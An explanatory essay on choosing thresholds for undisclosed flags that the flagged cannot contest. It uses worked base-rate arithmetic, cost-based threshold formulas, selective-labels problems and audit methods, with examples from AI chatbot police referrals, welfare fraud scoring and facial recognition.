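# Setting AI flagging thresholds when the people flagged can neither see nor contest the flag

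## What is a flag, and what does its threshold decide?

A flag marks a person, an account or a case as needing attention, and either a computer system or a human reviewer can apply it. Banks flag payments, border agencies flag travellers, and companies that run chatbots flag conversations. Usually software scores each item and flags everything above a chosen level, called the threshold. Some flagged cases then go to an authority that can investigate, refuse, detain or prosecute, a step called escalation or referral.

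Flags are often undisclosed, meaning that the person flagged does not hear about the flag and has no procedure to challenge it. Secrecy can be justified, since a suspect who is warned may destroy evidence or run. But it also excludes the person best placed to point out a mistake, so whoever set the threshold loses a common way of learning that it is wrong. They then have to decide whether the missing feedback is itself a reason to move the threshold.

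### From a score to an arrest

Detection systems usually produce probabilities rather than a yes or a no, and engineers choose the level of confidence that triggers an alert. Maria Lungu and Steven Johnson, who study technology and public administration at the University of Virginia, explain this process in Route Fifty's *How AI can lead to false arrests and wrongful convictions*. Vendors and agencies tend to adjust the threshold out of public view.

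A threshold can also be a verbal standard that people apply, and a single case may have to pass both a numerical threshold and a verbal one. *Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, 2026) describes such a process for ChatGPT. Automated tools first flag accounts, using methods that include classifiers, which are models that estimate whether material belongs to a category. Trained staff then read the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or send the case on for a deeper investigation, in which staff rate the risk against structured criteria and consult mental health and behavioural experts on hard cases. If staff find an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police, even if the user has not specified a target, a means or a time. The post gives the wording of this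 standard but no figure for the numerical threshold the software uses.

A Brazilian case shows the later steps. According to Teletica's *Peligrosa consulta hecha a Chatgpt provocó que la Policía lo detuviera* (2026), a BBC News Mundo report, a 36-year-old farmer spent almost two months writing to ChatGPT about what police describe as plans to kill his eight-year-old son, attack other people and then kill himself. OpenAI reported the messages to the FBI, which alerted the Brazilian authorities. The justice ministry's cybercrime unit passed the case to the state police. They believed the man meant to kill the boy before 20 June, so they moved fast and arrested him three days later, on the 19th. On his property they found four bottles of unidentified substances and a knotted rope.

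Who knows what changes at each of these steps. While software is scoring messages, only the company can know that a score exists. Its reviewers know what the user typed but not much about the user's life. The police in this case could establish that the farmer had little or no contact with his son beyond paying maintenance, which is hard to learn from a chat log. The user already knows such things, but OpenAI doesn't describe any step at which a reviewer asks. The police can find out far more about the man than the company can, but they start from whatever the company sends them. The farmer's lawyer complains that investigators received only his client's messages and none of ChatGPT's replies (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The person under suspicion typically finds out last, when the authority acts, if he finds out at all.

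### What the flagged person knows

Many people never learn that they were flagged. If a reviewer dismisses the flag as low risk, the account is unaffected, and OpenAI does not mention notifying the user. That may do no harm. But a referral to the police can also go unnoticed if they open a file and investigate the person without taking any visible step, and that file may still count against the person later.

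Others learn of a consequence, such as a refused application, a closed account or a police visit, but not its cause. Lungu and Johnson describe Taki Allen, a 17-year-old in Baltimore whom police handcuffed at gunpoint in October 2025 because an AI-enhanced camera had misidentified the bag of crisps in his pocket as a gun. Allen could at least show that he had no gun by emptying his pockets. Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent five months in jail after facial recognition software wrongly linked her to frauds in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. Someone in her position who does not know that a face match started the case can deny the crime, but cannot ask to see the match or how strong it was. Companies do not always give a reason either. In *Transparency & content moderation*, OpenAI says only that it "may notify" a user of its reasons for a sanction and "may reassess"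 on appeal.

Some people know why they were flagged but have nowhere to contest it. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a user of OpenAI's forum says they lost their account for "Cyber Abuse" after pasting in the CVs of candidates for security-testing jobs. They appealed and received a form letter that ruled out any further appeal. Nobody has checked this story, and the user did have a limited appeal, but someone reported to the police may not have even that. OpenAI says that people can appeal its enforcement decisions, such as bans, but it mentions no appeal against a referral. It is hard to see what a successful one would achieve, because OpenAI can't undo a referral as it can a ban once the police have the information. The Brazilian farmer has a lawyer, and if prosecutors charge him, a court will decide whether he committed a crime, but he has no forum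 in which to contest OpenAI's decision to report him.

Contestability is a person's practical ability to learn of a decision, respond to it and have it corrected, directly or through a representative. A letter giving reasons would restore some of that ability to a person who was refused without explanation. It would not help the recruiter, who already knew the reason but had no one to read a response.

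### Two kinds of error

A false positive is a flag on someone who is not doing what the system looks for. A miss, or false negative, is a real case that the system or its reviewers did not escalate. The base rate is the share of people screened who are real cases, and precision is the share of people flagged who are real cases.

All four definitions require somebody to tell a real case from a false one, which is hard when the system looks for violence that has not happened yet. A court sometimes comes close to settling the question. A Florida man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, OpenAI reported him, and he received eight years' probation, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*. The Brazilian case is much less clear. The police say that what they found at the farm confirmed everything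 the company had told them, while the man's lawyer says his client was talking nonsense to a chatbot. The man left custody after 54 days because the investigation was running late. When Teletica reported the story in mid-September, he faced no charges, but he wore an electronic tag and the inquiry was still open. Under Brazilian law, a crime normally counts as committed only once a person begins to carry it out. Because the police arrested him before the day they feared, nobody can find out what he would have done.

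An invented example avoids the difficulty because we can specify in advance how many users are planning an attack. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and 100 of them are planning one, a base rate of one in a million. A detector catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 90 planners and about 100,000 of the other 99,999,900 users, so fewer than one in a thousand of the people flagged are planning an attack.

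Now add human reviewers, who pass on 80% of the real cases and 1% of the false ones. The police receive 72 real referrals and about 1,000 false ones:

precision = 72 ÷ (72 + 1,000) ≈ 7%

The misses number 28. The detector never flagged 10 of those planners, and the reviewers saw the other 18 and let them go. Review has raised precision about 75-fold, and there are still 14 innocent people in the pile for every planner. (This supposes that reviewers really can throw out 99 false flags in 100, which is far from certain.)

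The company could truthfully announce that it reports only one innocent user in 100,000, but an officer who opens one of the referrals should expect, before reading it, a 93% chance that it is wrong. People easily confuse these two figures. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* describes a similar real case from the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff. Police facial recognition software scanned about 170,000 fans and flagged 2,470 as possible matches for people of interest, and 2,297 of those flags were wrong. The false flags amounted to about 1.4% of the crowd but 93% of all flags, which leaves a precision of 7%, as in the invented case. The Cardiff figures don't include how many people of interest the software missed.

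Precision is low mainly because so few users are planning attacks. If 10,000 of the 100 million users were, the same detector and reviewers would send the police 7,200 real cases and the same 1,000 or so false ones, and precision would rise to 88%. A vendor's accuracy figure is therefore little guide to precision unless one also knows how rare the real cases are. Scientific American gives the example of a medical test that never misses a disease but wrongly alarms 1% of healthy people. If the disease affects one person in 1,000 and a doctor tests people at random, someone who tests positive has only about a 9% chance of being ill. A positive result means more for a patient who has a rash and a fever, because the disease is much more common among people with those symptoms. By the same logic, a detector will be more precise when it is used only on people whom somebody already has reason to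 suspect than when it is used on everybody.

### Moving the threshold

The threshold determines how a system's errors divide between misses and false positives. Settings range from flagging everyone, which misses nobody, to flagging nobody, which misses everyone the system should catch. Schneier on Security's *Base Rate Fallacy* describes the curve between these extremes and the "sweet spot" that sellers like to advertise, where misses and false positives are both low. In mass screening, even the sweet spot can produce a great many false suspects, because a small false-positive rate applies to so many people.

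The middle row of the table below is the example above, and the other two rows are other invented settings of the same detector. The table assumes the reviewers' success rates are the same at every setting, which favors the low setting, where they would have a million flags to read. Precision is calculated for the referrals.

| Threshold | Planners flagged | Others flagged | Real referrals | False referrals | Precision | Misses |
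|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95 | 1,000,000 | 76 | 10,000 | 0.8% | 24 |
| Middle | 90 | 100,000 | 72 | 1,000 | 7% | 28 |
| High | 60 | 10,000 | 48 | 100 | 32% | 52 |

Lowering the threshold from the middle setting to the low one flags four more planners and 9,000 more innocent people, or 2,250 for each planner. Raising it from the middle setting to the high one spares 900 innocent people but misses 24 more planners, or about 38 people spared for each planner missed. The tradeoff depends heavily on where the threshold already stands, so lowering it "a little to be safe" can mean flagging a few dozen more innocent people for each extra planner caught, or thousands. A better detector could reduce both errors at once, but moving the threshold on a given detector reduces one only by increasing the other.

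Developers have standard methods for plotting this trade-off, but Lungu and Johnson note that none of them determines how much uncertainty a society is willing to tolerate. The choice between the rows depends on how much worse a missed attack is than a false referral, and a formula can make that comparison explicit. The table also treats every false referral as equally harmful. Some of those 1,000 people could clear up the mistake with one phone call if they were told about it, while others might be detained for months.

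### Where these flags occur

Undisclosed flags are a live issue in at least four fields.

Border and asylum authorities screen passengers and applicants. *An Explainer on the Base Rate Fallacy and PNR*, by epicenter.works, concerns the booking records that airlines hand to governments. It describes a hypothetical system that screens a million people, finds 99 of the 100 terrorists among them, and wrongly flags 9,999 others.

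Welfare agencies score claimants for signs of fraud, and banks score transactions for signs of money laundering. The cases that stand out go to investigators or to a state financial intelligence unit.

Online services report suspected child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearing house. OpenAI says the center reviews the reports and sends them to the police. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports from OpenAI alone in the first half of 2026, though a single user can account for several.

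Finally, AI companies have begun to report users who seem likely to hurt somebody. OpenAI made more than 200 such referrals between July and September 2026, but Rijo points out that this total came without outcomes or a number of users to compare it with. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after Anthropic reported her conversations with its chatbot Claude.

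## How is a threshold calculated, and what does the lack of an appeal change?

The standard rule for setting a threshold weighs the two kinds of error against each other. Suppose a reviewer thinks a case has probability p of being real. If she escalates it, she is wrong only if the case is false, so the expected cost of escalating is (1 − p) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a false positive. If she drops it, she is wrong only if the case is real, so the expected cost of dropping it is p × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a miss. Escalating is the cheaper choice when

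p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

and collecting the terms in p turns this into a threshold:

p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false positive, the threshold is 1%, and the reviewer should escalate some people who are almost certainly innocent. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate. The harm need not be financial, and Elkan mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies the same rule to donated kidneys, which a model either keeps in the normal allocation sequence or routes outside it. The main results treat wrongly keeping a kidney in the sequence as twice as bad as wrongly removing one, so a kidney stays only if the model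 puts the probability that it belongs there at two-thirds or more.

This short formula assumes that correct decisions result in no harm. Elkan's full version includes the harm from each of the four possible outcomes, and only the differences between them affect the threshold. C_FN is therefore the extra harm of missing a real case rather than catching it, which is easy to overstate. If the police would prevent only half of the planned attacks they hear about, a miss adds, on average, half the harm of an attack, because the other half of the attacks would happen anyway.

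### From juries to referrals

Lawyers use the same formula to ask how sure a jury should be before it convicts. John Kaplan proposed it in the *Stanford Law Review* in 1968. According to the summary in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”*, a jury should convict if the probability of guilt is above 1 ÷ (1 + Dg/Di), where Dg is the disutility (the badness) of acquitting a guilty person and Di that of convicting an innocent one. Multiplying top and bottom by Di gives Di ÷ (Di + Dg), the rule above in other letters. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the jury has to be 91% sure. In an ordinary civil suit, where courts regard the two errors as about equally serious, anything over 50% is enough.

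Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, finds the usual case for a high criminal standard incomplete. Courts point to how much a defendant stands to lose, but letting a dangerous person go is also a serious error, and if both harms grow by the same factor, the threshold stays the same. Kaplow's larger criticism is that weighing the two errors in the case at hand ignores how the standard of proof affects other people's behavior. That effect is the main reason the standard matters when a court punishes past acts, because a low standard deters harmful acts but also discourages innocent ones that might be mistaken for them. Weighing the two errors works much better for decisions about future conduct, such as whether to license a driver, where the right threshold for refusal can be very low if the possible harm is great. An examiner should want more assurance about someone who will carry hazardous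 cargo than about an ordinary motorist.

A referral about a planned attack mostly concerns future conduct, so the formula suits it reasonably well. A fraud flag also concerns past conduct. Both are likely to deter some legitimate behavior, because people who fear a referral may stop confiding in a chatbot, and people who fear an inquiry may not claim a benefit they are owed. A full account would add those losses to the harm from false positives, even though they fall on people who are never flagged.

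Escalation also differs from a verdict in that someone else still has to decide. In *Multistage Adjudication*, Kaplow (2013) argues that when a case concerns future conduct, an early stage should pass it on if the harm the next stage will prevent exceeds the harm it will do by mistake plus the cost of the proceedings, including the cost to the person under suspicion. Passing a case on is most worthwhile when the next stage can tell real cases from false ones cheaply.

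*Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (2026) describes software that screens grant applications, where a low threshold does little harm. Funding agencies can let weak proposals through because expert reviewers will reject them later after some extra reading, whereas a good proposal that the software screens out is never reconsidered. The same argument would support a low threshold for police referrals if the police could reliably discover a mistake before it did much damage. But they lose one of the best ways to discover it if they never hear from the person flagged.

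### Calibrated scores

The rule only works with probabilities, which many scores are not. A score is calibrated if, for example, about 4% of the cases scored at 4% turn out to be real. A system can rank real cases above false ones and still be badly calibrated. Elkan notes that naive Bayes, a simple and common type of classifier, tends to rank cases correctly but give estimates too close to 0 or 1. If engineers apply a calculated threshold of 4% to such scores, they will flag a different group of people from the one they intended.

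Rare cases cause a particular problem. Developers may train a classifier on equal numbers of real and false examples, since otherwise it would see hardly any real ones, and its scores are then correct only for a population in which half of all cases are real. Elkan derives the correction, which is simplest in odds (the probability that a case is real divided by the probability that it is not). With half-and-half training, one multiplies the odds that the score implies by the odds of a real case in the population being screened. A score of 99% means odds of 99 to 1. If one user in a million is a real case, the corrected odds are about 99 to a million, so a person whom the software scores at 99% has roughly a one-in-10,000 chance of being a real case. (This supposes that real and false cases otherwise look as they did in training.)

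Guard models are AI models that screen messages for harmful content, and their confidence estimates can be unreliable. *Safety-Flag* (2026) cites an audit that tested nine of them on twelve benchmarks and found overconfidence. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), LLaDA-Guard was the best-calibrated model, but its confidence still differed from its accuracy by an average of almost 9 percentage points. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, two of the strongest classifiers, had less reliable confidence estimates than LLaDA-Guard.

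Reasoning before a verdict can make a guard model's scores less useful for setting a threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a guard that reasons first with one that only gives a label. The label-only guard's confidence was off by 4.3 points on average, and a simple adjustment cut that to 1.5. The reasoning guard gave 99.8% of items a score of practically zero or one, leaving almost no room to adjust a threshold. When limited to flagging 1% of harmless items, it kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful ones.

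An average gap of 1.5 points may be good enough for removing rude comments, but it is very large compared with the thresholds the formula gives for rare and terrible crimes, which can be well under 1%. Checking calibration at that level also takes a lot of work. If 10,000 people each have a true probability of 0.04%, an investigator would have to look into all of them to find the expected four real cases. Human reviewers who apply a verbal standard, such as OpenAI's "imminent and credible risk", have a similar difficulty. The phrase has to correspond to some probability in practice, but reviewers can't learn which one unless somebody tells them how their cases turned out.

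### What an uncorrected mistake costs

The cost of a false positive depends on how long the mistake lasts. Suppose, with invented figures, that a false flag costs an innocent person 1 unit at first contact with the authority and 1 more for each month until somebody corrects it, while a miss costs 100. If the person can challenge the flag and clear it up in 3 months, C_FP is 4:

threshold = 4 ÷ (4 + 100) ≈ 3.8%

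If nobody corrects it for 60 months, C_FP is 61:

threshold = 61 ÷ (61 + 100) ≈ 37.9%

The second row of the table repeats the calculation for a much graver miss.

| Cost of a miss | Correction after 3 months | No correction for 60 months |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.8% | 37.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.04% | 0.6% |

The lack of correction raises the threshold about tenfold in the first row and fifteenfold in the second. But 0.6% is still very low. An authority using that threshold would be right to act even on cases that are more than 99% likely to be false, although the people flagged might spend five years under suspicion. For the invented chatbot detector in the previous section, with a miss weighted at 10,000, the low setting is the least harmful of the three if mistakes last 3 months, and the middle setting is the least harmful if they last 60 months.

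A higher threshold also harms people, because it misses more real cases. Take a group of people who each have a 20% chance of being real cases. In the first row, the authority should hear about them if they can contest the flag, but not if they can't. Not reporting them misses one real case for every four innocent people spared. A working appeal therefore helps potential victims as well as the wrongly flagged, because it makes acting on weaker evidence reasonable.

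Appeals correct mistakes sooner by using what the affected person knows. In *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, Shavell (1995) argues that losing parties have information about whether a decision was wrong, and that a higher tribunal can use it with few resources because it hears only the cases they bring.

Three months may be optimistic even for people who can answer. PS News (2023) reports that Rotterdam's risk-scoring algorithm selected a woman named Ceelie for a welfare fraud investigation in 2021. She had to explain why her brother had sent her €150 for her sixtieth birthday. The investigators found no wrongdoing, but she said they took more than five months to close the case.

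An appeal lowers the threshold much less if few people manage to use it. If half of the wrongly flagged clear their names in 3 months and the other half wait 60, the average false positive does 32.5 units of harm and the threshold in the first row is still 24.5%. Telling people about flags can also tip off real suspects. If notice halved the benefit of catching a real case, from 100 units to 50, the threshold with a 3-month correction would be 7.4% instead of 3.8%. Notice would then make sense only where the months it saved innocent people outweighed the benefit lost by alerting guilty ones.

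### Why actual thresholds differ

The formula includes the harm to everyone, but the organisation that sets the threshold usually bears only some of it. A company that reports an innocent user may lose a customer, while the user faces a police visit. Suppose a false referral does the company 0.1 units of harm and a miss does it the full 100, through lawsuits and public anger. Its own best threshold is then 0.1%, whether the user's trouble lasts 3 months or 60, so the lack of an appeal does not raise the threshold as it should. Legal penalties for missed cases can push the company's threshold even further below the one that counts everyone's harm.

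Appeals make decision-makers bear some of the consequences of their bad decisions. Shavell (2006) argues in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* that the threat of reversal leads adjudicators to decide better, often without anyone having to appeal. People who don't know they were flagged can't appeal, so they can't make that threat.

Often, though, the number of investigators determines the threshold, rather than costs. In *Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints*, Fraiman and Fraiman (2026) show that a unit that can follow up only a limited share of cases should rank them by how much more likely the evidence is if the case is real than if it is false, then work down from the top until its time runs out. The threshold is the level that fills the available hours, so it falls when the unit hires and rises when it cuts staff.

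Fraiman and Fraiman also prove that each capacity limit gives the same decisions as an ordinary classifier that assumes a different base rate. In effect, a staffing budget sets how many false positives are accepted to avoid one miss, and quite possibly nobody has discussed that tradeoff. Flagging more cases than the staff can handle doesn't avoid the problem. If a system flags 4,000 people and investigators only have time for a random 1,000 of them, about three-quarters of the real cases it found are not investigated.

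Rotterdam's welfare department worked in roughly this way between 2017 and 2021. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained the city's model, found that officials ranked some 30,000 benefit recipients by risk score and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people in an average year. The city decided each year how many to invite for an interview, according to the Dutch government Algorithm Register's *Re-examining benefit recipients*, and it stopped using the model in early 2022. Taking the top 1,000 flags 1,000 people however much fraud there is, so if only 50 recipients were breaking the rules, at least 950 of those flagged would be false positives. The Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that auditors found residents could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, so a low-scoring person selected by another method had the same experience as someone near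 the top of the list.

Capacity should limit how many people are flagged, but it should not be a target. A fraud team with spare time should still leave alone anybody who scores below the cost-based threshold. Services that offer help are different, because an empty place helps nobody. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) studies services with a limited number of places and finds that in the simplest case, where nobody asks for a place unprompted, the best policy is to fill every place with the highest-scoring people. For flags, the right cut-off is the higher of the cost-based threshold and the one that capacity allows. If capacity sets the higher one, the organisation is missing cases that would be worth pursuing and has a reason to hire.

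Finally, both errors can do harm that nobody can undo, such as a murder after a miss or what happens to a refugee after a wrongful deportation. When most of the harm from a false flag comes at first contact, the speed of correction matters much less. If first contact does 100 units of harm instead of 1, and a miss also does 100, the threshold is 50.7% when the flag is corrected after 3 months and 61.5% when it goes uncorrected for 60 months. Taki Allen, the teenager with the bag of crisps, could prove his innocence on the spot, but police had already handcuffed him, so only a check before they set out would have helped.

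A rule of always avoiding irreversible harm doesn't help when both choices risk it. American courts face a version of this problem with injunctions, which are orders to do or stop doing something. Under the test Kaplow quotes, a party who wants a permanent injunction must show irreparable injury, but the court also weighs the hardship to each side.

### Can these costs go on one scale?

To calculate the threshold, somebody has to say how many months of wrongful suspicion are as bad as one death, and many would say that no such number exists. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, Kaplan's formula assumes that different harms can be given numerical values and compared between people. In *Trial by Mathematics*, Tribe argues more broadly that mathematical methods are much less useful in trials than their supporters think, and that even if they made trials more accurate, they would conflict too much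 with other important values for courts to use them generally.

Equal treatment is an obvious candidate for one of those values. Kaplan accepted that the required probability of guilt would vary with the crime and even with the particular defendant. Applied to flags, this means an authority could act on weaker evidence against someone who can clear their name quickly than against someone who can't, so having a good lawyer could, strangely, lower the evidence needed to act against a person.

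The standard reply is that every threshold already implies a ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false positive. Rearranging the formula shows that an organisation which escalates at probability p acts as if a miss were (1 − p) ÷ p times as bad as a false positive. A threshold of 5% implies a ratio of 19, and 0.1% implies 999. An organisation that refuses to write the ratio down still uses one, and makes it harder for outsiders to object to it. This is a good reply where software already produces scores, because an engineer has to put the cut-off somewhere. It is weaker against Tribe, because a jury can reach a verdict without anyone naming a number. It also doesn't show that a given ratio is right. The 100 and the 10,000 above are invented, and the choice between them moves the threshold more than the lack of an appeal does.

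The effect of an appeal is easier to defend than the level of the threshold, because it doesn't depend on comparing suspicion with death. At the threshold, the odds that a case is real equal C_FP ÷ C_FN. If correcting a false flag takes 60 months instead of 3, those odds are multiplied by 61 ÷ 4, or about 15, however much harm a miss does. This only requires comparing a short spell of wrongful suspicion with a long one for the same sort of person, and agencies could collect evidence about that from people who have been through it. Someone who thinks a certain threshold is right where people can contest a flag therefore has a reason to want a higher one where they can't, even if they won't put a figure on a missed attack. The exception is a person who believes that no number of false flags could outweigh one miss. Their threshold is zero in both situations, which means flagging everybody.

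## How can errors be measured when nobody can complain?

Without appeals, an organisation receives no complaints whether it wrongly flags ten people a year or ten thousand. The chatbot company in the earlier invented example sends the police about 1,000 false referrals and might never hear about any of them. It would probably hear about some of its misses, because an attack by a user whose messages its staff had dismissed could make the news. Such a company keeps getting reasons to lower its threshold and hardly any to raise it.

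### Selective labels

An organization can't fully measure its errors from its own case files, because it learns the true answer, such as whether a claimant really committed fraud, only for the cases it chose to investigate. Researchers call these true answers labels, and the difficulty is known as the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant would skip the trial only if the judge releases them. Medicine has a version called verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to a 1983 paper. If only some patients get the definitive test, their results can give a misleading picture of how accurate a diagnosis is. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other affected fields, including financial auditing, policing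 and content moderation.

Evaluators can answer some questions from the files. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that made very small loans. The company could tell from its records what would have happened if software had refused some of the loans that staff approved, because those borrowers had either repaid or defaulted. It couldn't tell what would have happened if the software had approved people whom staff turned away.

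An investigation shows whether a flag was right, much as approving a loan shows whether the borrower repays. A fraud unit that investigates everyone who scores above 80 can work out from its files how many innocent people a threshold of 90 would have spared and how many real cases it would have missed. It can't do the same for a threshold of 70, because it hasn't investigated the people who scored between 70 and 80. A company that refers users to the police knows even less, because the police do the investigating. Unless they report back, the company has no confirmed outcomes for users above or below its threshold, only its own reviewers' opinions.

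### Retraining on the system's own choices

Selective labels do more damage when engineers retrain a system on its own results. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, prove this for software that decides where to send patrols, using a simple model in which an urn holds red balls for district A and black balls for district B. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol the matching district and put the ball back, adding another of the same colour if they find a crime. If they find crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, the share of patrols going to B eventually approaches 100%. If the two rates are equal, the split settles at a random level that depends on which balls were in the urn at the start, and the police never learn that the rates are the same.

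Residents' own crime reports weaken this loop because they enter the data no matter where police patrol. By Ensign and colleagues' formula, if such reports carry half the weight in the data, A ends up with 46% of patrols, close to the 48% that its crime rate warrants. If they carry a tenth of the weight, A gets 38%, and if they carry a hundredth, 9%. A chatbot company's equivalent would be reports from victims or relatives about users it had not flagged, but it will receive few of these if attacks are rare. *Beyond Ads* (2021) warns of a similar loop in which software keeps sending inspectors to the same facilities.

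A fixed threshold can produce a large error in a single round of retraining. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example with two groups in which every person is a real case. The system receives true labels only for the smaller group, a tenth of the population, and is designed so that it can rate one group as more likely to be real cases only by rating the other as less likely. Retraining gives the smaller group the highest rating the system's settings allow, and so wrongly gives the other 90% the lowest.

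Their remedy is to train against the worst case for the people whose labels are missing, within limits that somebody supplies (for example, that between 0 and 2% of them are real cases). In a lending simulation, this worked almost as well as training on complete labels. But the guarantee weakens as the limits widen and as more people go uninvestigated. The hypothetical chatbot detector leaves 99.9% of users unflagged, so somebody still has to gather some information about them by other means.

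### Learning from disagreement between officials

Analysts can sometimes measure some of these errors without new investigations, because officials differ in how they decide similar cases. Contraction, a method from Lakkaraju and colleagues, starts with the most lenient judges, who release the most defendants and so leave the fewest outcomes unknown. Software picks some of those released defendants to detain until it is as strict as another judge. Analysts then compare how many of the defendants released by the software and by that judge fail to appear. A fraud unit could do something similar with the files of the investigator who opens the most cases.

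Correcting for unseen outcomes works best when cases are assigned to officials nearly at random. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, used such assignment of bail judges in New York City, and their predictions became more accurate. Elsewhere, exact answers can depend on assumptions that *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes as "overly strong". An official may also have acted on something nobody recorded, such as a defendant's manner in court. D'Amour explains that a randomised trial can still measure whether AI advice improves officials' decisions, but that the performance of the AI on its own can then only be placed within a range.

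A more familiar correction gives extra weight to investigated cases that resemble the uninvestigated ones. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that such methods often fail here, even when the files record everything the officials saw. A strict threshold is one obstacle, because it leaves no investigated cases below it to weight.

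### Checking a random sample of flags

A more direct approach is to pick closed flags at random and find out the truth about each one. Suppose auditors draw 400 flags that a company escalated and establish that 300 were unfounded. The estimated share of false positives is 75%, with a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 400) ≈ 4.2 percentage points

so the true share is probably between 71% and 79%. The margin is about the same whether the company escalated 10,000 cases or 10 million, which makes this a cheap audit for a large organisation. Comparing groups of people takes a bigger sample. If 40 of the 400 flags concern one nationality, the margin for that group is about 13 points.

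It is hard to establish that a flag was unfounded. Auditors who reread the same chat log know no more than the first reviewer did, so they mostly measure whether two people agree. They would learn more from the police file or from the person flagged, but asking that person would mean disclosing the flag. There is less reason to keep the flag secret once an investigation is over.

Dismissed flags need a separate sample, because reviewers wrongly dismiss some of them. In the invented example, reviewers wrongly dismissed 18 planners among about 99,000 flags. A random sample of 400 would have only a 7% chance of including any of the 18.

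### Looking for misses among everyone else

Suppose auditors check 3,000 randomly chosen users whom the software never flagged, and find no real case. If the true share of real cases among unflagged users is p, the chance of finding no real case in the sample is (1 − p)^3,000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ 3,000, so the 95% upper bound is 0.1%, or 100,000 people among 100 million users. The invented detector catches 90 planners and misses 10, but its owner could not tell from this sample whether it catches all of them or fewer than one in a thousand.

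Lowering the upper bound to 100 people would take 3 million checks without a single real case. In each check, a stranger reads the private conversations of someone nobody suspects. The auditors will also make mistakes, and wrongly suspecting just 0.1% of the people they check would create 3,000 new false positives. That is hard to justify for an estimate that would still be imprecise. Checking mainly people who score just below the threshold finds more real cases for the same intrusion, but it overlooks the detector's worst failures, which are planners whose messages score near zero.

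Planted test cases can be used even though real threats are rare. Testers write messages like those a real planner might send, mix them in with genuine ones and count how many reach the last step before referral. If 170 of 200 planted threats get there, the process catches 85% of them, give or take 5 points, and nobody has to read an unsuspected user's messages. Planted jokes and stories can test for false positives in the same way. However, the results apply only to the kinds of message the testers thought of, and reviewers who recognise a test may take more care than usual. Planted cases also don't measure the base rate, so they can't give precision on their own.

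### Random samples in two welfare systems

An organisation learns much more from random checks when the thing it is looking for is common. Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used a model to select parents for investigation when they claimed pay for time off with a sick child. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* analyses 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017, 5,082 of them selected by the model and 1,047 at random. In the random group, women made mistakes no more often than men, yet the model was over 1.5 times as likely to select women. The model's selections alone would not have revealed this, because flags on men were correct only 1.08 times as often as flags on women, which looks like nearly equal treatment.

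Even with a good sample, someone must decide what counts as a real case. For the agency's estimate of fraud, caseworkers checked randomly chosen applications and found at least one wrongly paid day in 20.2% of them. They did not establish whether any parent had meant to cheat. The agency counted two or more wrong days as fraud, which covered nearly a quarter of the faulty applications. A cut-off of four days would have lowered that share to just over 6%.

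The agency refused to give Lighthouse Reports the data on the 6,129 people. Its supervisory body, which had used the same data for a critical report in 2018, released them under freedom-of-information law. An outside audit was possible because this second public body held the data and was willing to share them. According to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*, the agency stopped using the model after the press investigation and an intervention by the data protection authority.

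Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) built random checks into the daily use of a model that screens requests for advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first Universal Credit payment. Staff review the requests the model rates as high-risk, along with a random sample of those it rates as low-risk. They do not see the rating and are not told that the model sent the case. This is a good design because a reviewer who knows that a case is high-risk may look harder for a reason to refuse it.

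The published result does not show how many flags are wrong. The main finding of DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) is that staff confirmed fraud 2.9 times as often among high-risk requests as in a random comparison sample. The fraud rates could be 29% and 10%, making 71% of flags false positives, or 2.9% and 1%, making 97% false positives. DWP says the comparison sample combines high-risk and low-risk cases "in equal proportions", but in a simple half-and-half mix the ratio could not exceed 2, because half the sample would have the same fraud rate as the flagged group. Presumably DWP weighted the sample in a way it does not explain. It also counts a request as fraudulent when staff refuse it, so it treats any mistaken decisions as correct.

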